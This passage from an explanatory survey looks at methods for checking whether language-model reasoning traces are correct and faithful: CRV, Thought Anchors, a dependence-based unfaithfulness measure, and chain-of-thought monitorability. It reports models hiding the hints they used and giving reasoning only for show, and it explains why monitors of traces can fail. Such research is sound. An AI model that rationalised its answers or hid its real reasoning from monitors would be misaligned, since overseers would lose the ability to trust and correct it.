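| Best baseline using output probabilities | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Best baseline using internal activity | 53.6 | 69.4 | 56.5 |

CRV beats every baseline when it has been trained on the same kind of task. But none of the baselines reads the step. Those in the fourth row measure things like the model's confidence in its next token, so the comparison doesn't show that looking inside a model works better than reading what it wrote. On the arithmetic task, a program that compares the expression's value before and after each step would catch most errors, and the researchers used such a program to help label the data. On GSM8K, the labels came from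 a larger language model that read the text, so CRV was learning to predict that model's judgments.

The scores are also too low for practical use. CRV has to flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps to catch 95% of the incorrect ones. Only 1.2% of the steps in that dataset are incorrect, so about 97% of its flags would be false alarms. The paper presents CRV as a scientific instrument, partly because building a graph for every step takes so much computation.

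The transfer results suggest that a wrong step in arithmetic looks different inside the model from a wrong step in a word problem. A classifier trained on GSM8K scored 45.8 on the true-or-false expressions, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks mostly solved this, but it requires labelled errors from every kind of reasoning the classifier will be used on, and nobody has such a collection for legal or everyday arguments.

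### Steps that come from the text

CRV uses a simple pattern-matching program to cut the written trace into steps, then builds one graph for each. It doesn't discover the model's own steps. If the model did the work for its third step while writing the first, CRV would have no way to represent that. Looking inside the model therefore doesn't settle how finely to divide its reasoning.

Using the last token causes another problem. A language model's output at any position is a prediction of the next token, so a graph taken at the end of "7 × 14 = 98" traces what the model is about to write after 98. The graph may contain signs of how the model got to 98, but it doesn't directly explain that. Taking the graph at the last token of the previous step, just before the model starts the step in question, lowered the score to 86.0 on arithmetic but gave 70.3 on GSM8K, slightly higher than before. So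 some errors seem predictable before the model has written any of the step.

The paper's most interesting evidence comes from changing features inside the model. When asked to compute 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. After the researchers set to zero a strongly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In a second case, the model computed −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42, and strengthening a multiplication feature corrected the answer to −41.

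Reading a trace can't show that a particular feature affects what the model writes. But these are two selected cases, and the paper doesn't report how often such repairs work. Turning off a multiplication feature would probably discourage multiplication regardless of what caused the mistake.

CRV also predicts whether a step is correct, not whether it is faithful. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses similar tools to test faithfulness. It builds one graph from the displayed text and another from the model's internal activity during each sentence, and treats a large difference between them as a sign of unfaithfulness. This is closer to what is needed to detect the manager's influence on Dana's case. However, the internal graph only approximates the model's computation, so the approximation could also cause a difference. This method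 also takes its units from the written sentences.

### Sentences that change the outcome

A simpler way to test whether a model uses a sentence is to remove it. *Thought Anchors* does this with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten math problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The main results come from 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each problem.

To measure the effect of a sentence $S$, the researchers have the model continue the trace 100 times from just after $S$. They also have it continue 100 times from just before $S$, so that it writes some other sentence $T$ in its place. They keep only the runs in which $T$ means something different, and compare the final answers:

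$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of answers with $S$, and $p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)$ is the distribution when a different sentence, $T$, replaces it. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are the same. If the model answered 19 in 90% of runs with $S$ and 40% of runs without it, and 20 in the rest, the importance would be about 0.75.

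Plans and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, had the largest effects by this measure, ahead of calculations and recalled facts. Calculations matter most by an older measure, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. The rankings differ because a plan often makes the later calculation inevitable. For example, once the reasoning includes a plan to convert a number to decimal, the model will do the conversion even if someone removes the first line of working.

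In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20. It then decided to check, and in sentence 13 it started converting the number to decimal. It got 419,430, found that this has 19 binary digits, and eventually realized that the two counts differed because the leading zero doesn't count. The expected accuracy had been falling before sentence 13 and rose sharply at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

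A second method suppresses a sentence instead of replacing it. To find which later sentences depend directly on it, the researchers prevent all later tokens from attending to it and measure how much the predictions for each later sentence change. In the example, this linked the decision to check, the later remark about the discrepancy, and the explanation to one another. The results correlate only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average), and the paper acknowledges that suppression puts the model in a situation unlike any in its training.

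A third method identifies parts of the network that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. These parts also focused on plans, doubts and self-checks, although a sentence's position in the trace affects the result too.

Methods that discard plans and doubts therefore discard the sentences that seem to steer the model most. This does no harm when the aim is to check the argument. The argument for 19 digits rests on the decimal value and a formula for counting binary digits, not on the decision to convert. But a reader who sees only the premises won't learn why the model abandoned 20. A dependency graph meant to explain the process needs a second kind of arrow, from a plan or doubt to whatever it prompted. Lee and colleagues' graphs already have such links.

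A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Removing a sentence the model used changes little if the model would have reached the same claim another way. The choice of problems probably matters too, since a plan has more influence when the outcome is uncertain. A high score shows that a sentence affected what came next, but not why the model wrote it. For example, the manager's note could have prompted an influential plan that never mentions the note.

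### Stated support and actual dependence

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* compares what a step should depend on with what the model's predictions do depend on. A language model first draws a graph of semantic support, which links each step to a minimal set of earlier steps as its premises. A step is off-path if no chain of support leads from it to the answer. The paper then considers five versions of the same trace, which differ in what the model may use, besides the question, to predict each step.

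| Graph | Earlier steps available to the answer and the steps that lead to it | Earlier steps available to off-path steps |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | All | All |
| $F_Y$ | All | Supporting steps only |
| $H$ | Supporting steps only | Supporting steps only |
| $H_Y$ | Supporting steps only | None |
| $B$ | None | None |

Moving down the table removes one kind of dependence at a time. For each step, the calculation comes down to two comparisons. $D_1$ measures how much the model's predictions change when it loses everything except the supporting steps. $D_2$ measures how much they change again when it loses those as well. The unfaithfulness of the step is

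$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

and the score for a whole trace uses the totals over all steps and the answer. For example, Sam's change depends on the cost of the pens and the amount he paid. If the model's prediction of the change also shifts when someone removes a remark about the colour of the pens, that shift counts towards $D_1$. The paper also defines inefficiency, which is the share of the total dependence that belongs to off-path steps.

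To test the measure, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B the answer from its own earlier response, said that an expert considered it correct, and told the model not to mention this. The unfaithfulness score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a collection of mathematical problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder collection, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine several facts, but the score for the whole trace didn't rise. When the researchers secretly gave the model an outline of the reasoning, the whole-trace score rose instead, most clearly on the factual questions (from 26.0% to 32.8%). The measure therefore responds to hidden help roughly where expected.

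But the measure can detect such help only indirectly. Both comparisons leave the question in place, so they measure how much a step depends on other steps, not on the question. In the clearest case of rationalisation, a model takes its answer entirely from a hint in the question and its trace makes no difference. Both $D_1$ and $D_2$ are then zero for the answer, so the measure can't score it, because the score would be zero divided by zero.

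The measure may also count legitimate influences as unfaithful. In the base-16 problem, the decision to convert to decimal strongly affected the later steps but wasn't a premise of them, so their dependence on it could count towards $D_1$. The prescribed format reduces this problem by putting each step's subgoal inside the step. Without that format, the answer's unfaithfulness on MATH was 9.2%, about three times the figure with it, although the two averages don't cover exactly the same questions. The choice of model that draws the graph seems to matter less, since graphs by three models agreed closely, with F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95.

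The main finding is that models tend to be less certain of their unfaithful answers. Across models and question sets, the correlation between an answer's unfaithfulness and the model's uncertainty about it ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. Part of this correlation may come from the measure itself, because removing some context hardly changes a model's predictions when it is almost certain of its answer. Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was right, so a checker can't use a correct answer as evidence that the trace is faithful.

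Deleting all the off-path steps and having the model answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and question set. *Thought Anchors* found that plans and doubts had large effects, but it made the model rewrite everything after the missing sentence. In the deletion experiment, the rest of the trace stayed as it was, so any plan or doubt among the deleted steps had already had its effect. Pruning a finished trace therefore often leaves the answer it supports unchanged, but the model might not have produced the rest of the trace without the pruned parts.

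The researchers also tried to train models to be more faithful by rewarding steps that the model could predict from their supporting steps alone. For Qwen3-4B on MATH, unfaithfulness was 19.7% after this training and 19.8% after ordinary training on correct answers. Also removing off-path steps from the training traces lowered it to 18.3%, still above the untrained model's 17.3%. Inefficiency was much easier to reduce, and accuracy didn't fall in either case.

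### When the model needs its trace

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect reasoning traces on hard problems to be informative. They want to monitor traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but their argument applies to reasoning in general.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed number of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). A result that appears in a late layer can't return to an earlier one unless the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. A calculation with thousands of operations, each needing the result of the one before, won't fit into one pass through the layers. The model has to write down some intermediate results, so the trace serves as its working memory.

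Korbak and colleagues add that people can, by default, understand what a model writes in its chain of thought, because it learned to use language from human text. They distinguish needing to think out loud from merely tending to. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write an honest account of it, but it doesn't have to.

The distinction weakens some of the evidence for unfaithfulness. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) argues that researchers have focused too much on tasks where models don't need a trace and can produce reasoning that is only for show. He cites work by Google DeepMind and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which suggests that traces are more faithful on harder tasks. On this view, the manager's note is a misleading example, since Dana's case is easy enough to decide without writing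 anything. A checker could test whether the model needs a trace by having it answer without one. If accuracy falls sharply, the model probably relies at least partly on the trace.

That still wouldn't show that any particular step is faithful. The argument implies only that a hard problem's trace contains some information the model uses, not which sentences contain it or whether a step uses the premises it cites. A model might need the number 419,430 from its trace and ignore the explanation around it. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that other relevant reasoning may not be written down, and that a model could in principle give words meanings that people can't decode. As models become able to do more within their layers, fewer tasks will require a trace, and new designs that reason without words could remove the requirement altogether. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning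 of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Training models to write in a checkable form could also make their traces less faithful. When developers reward only correct answers, the trace serves only to help the model find them. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding the trace itself, such as for valid steps or a certain style, might make it a less faithful record. Training a model to prefer traces that pass VeriCoT is a reward of this kind. Developers could let the model reason freely and train only the argument it writes afterward, but this might not avoid the problem, because the same network usually writes both and the training could change the free reasoning too.
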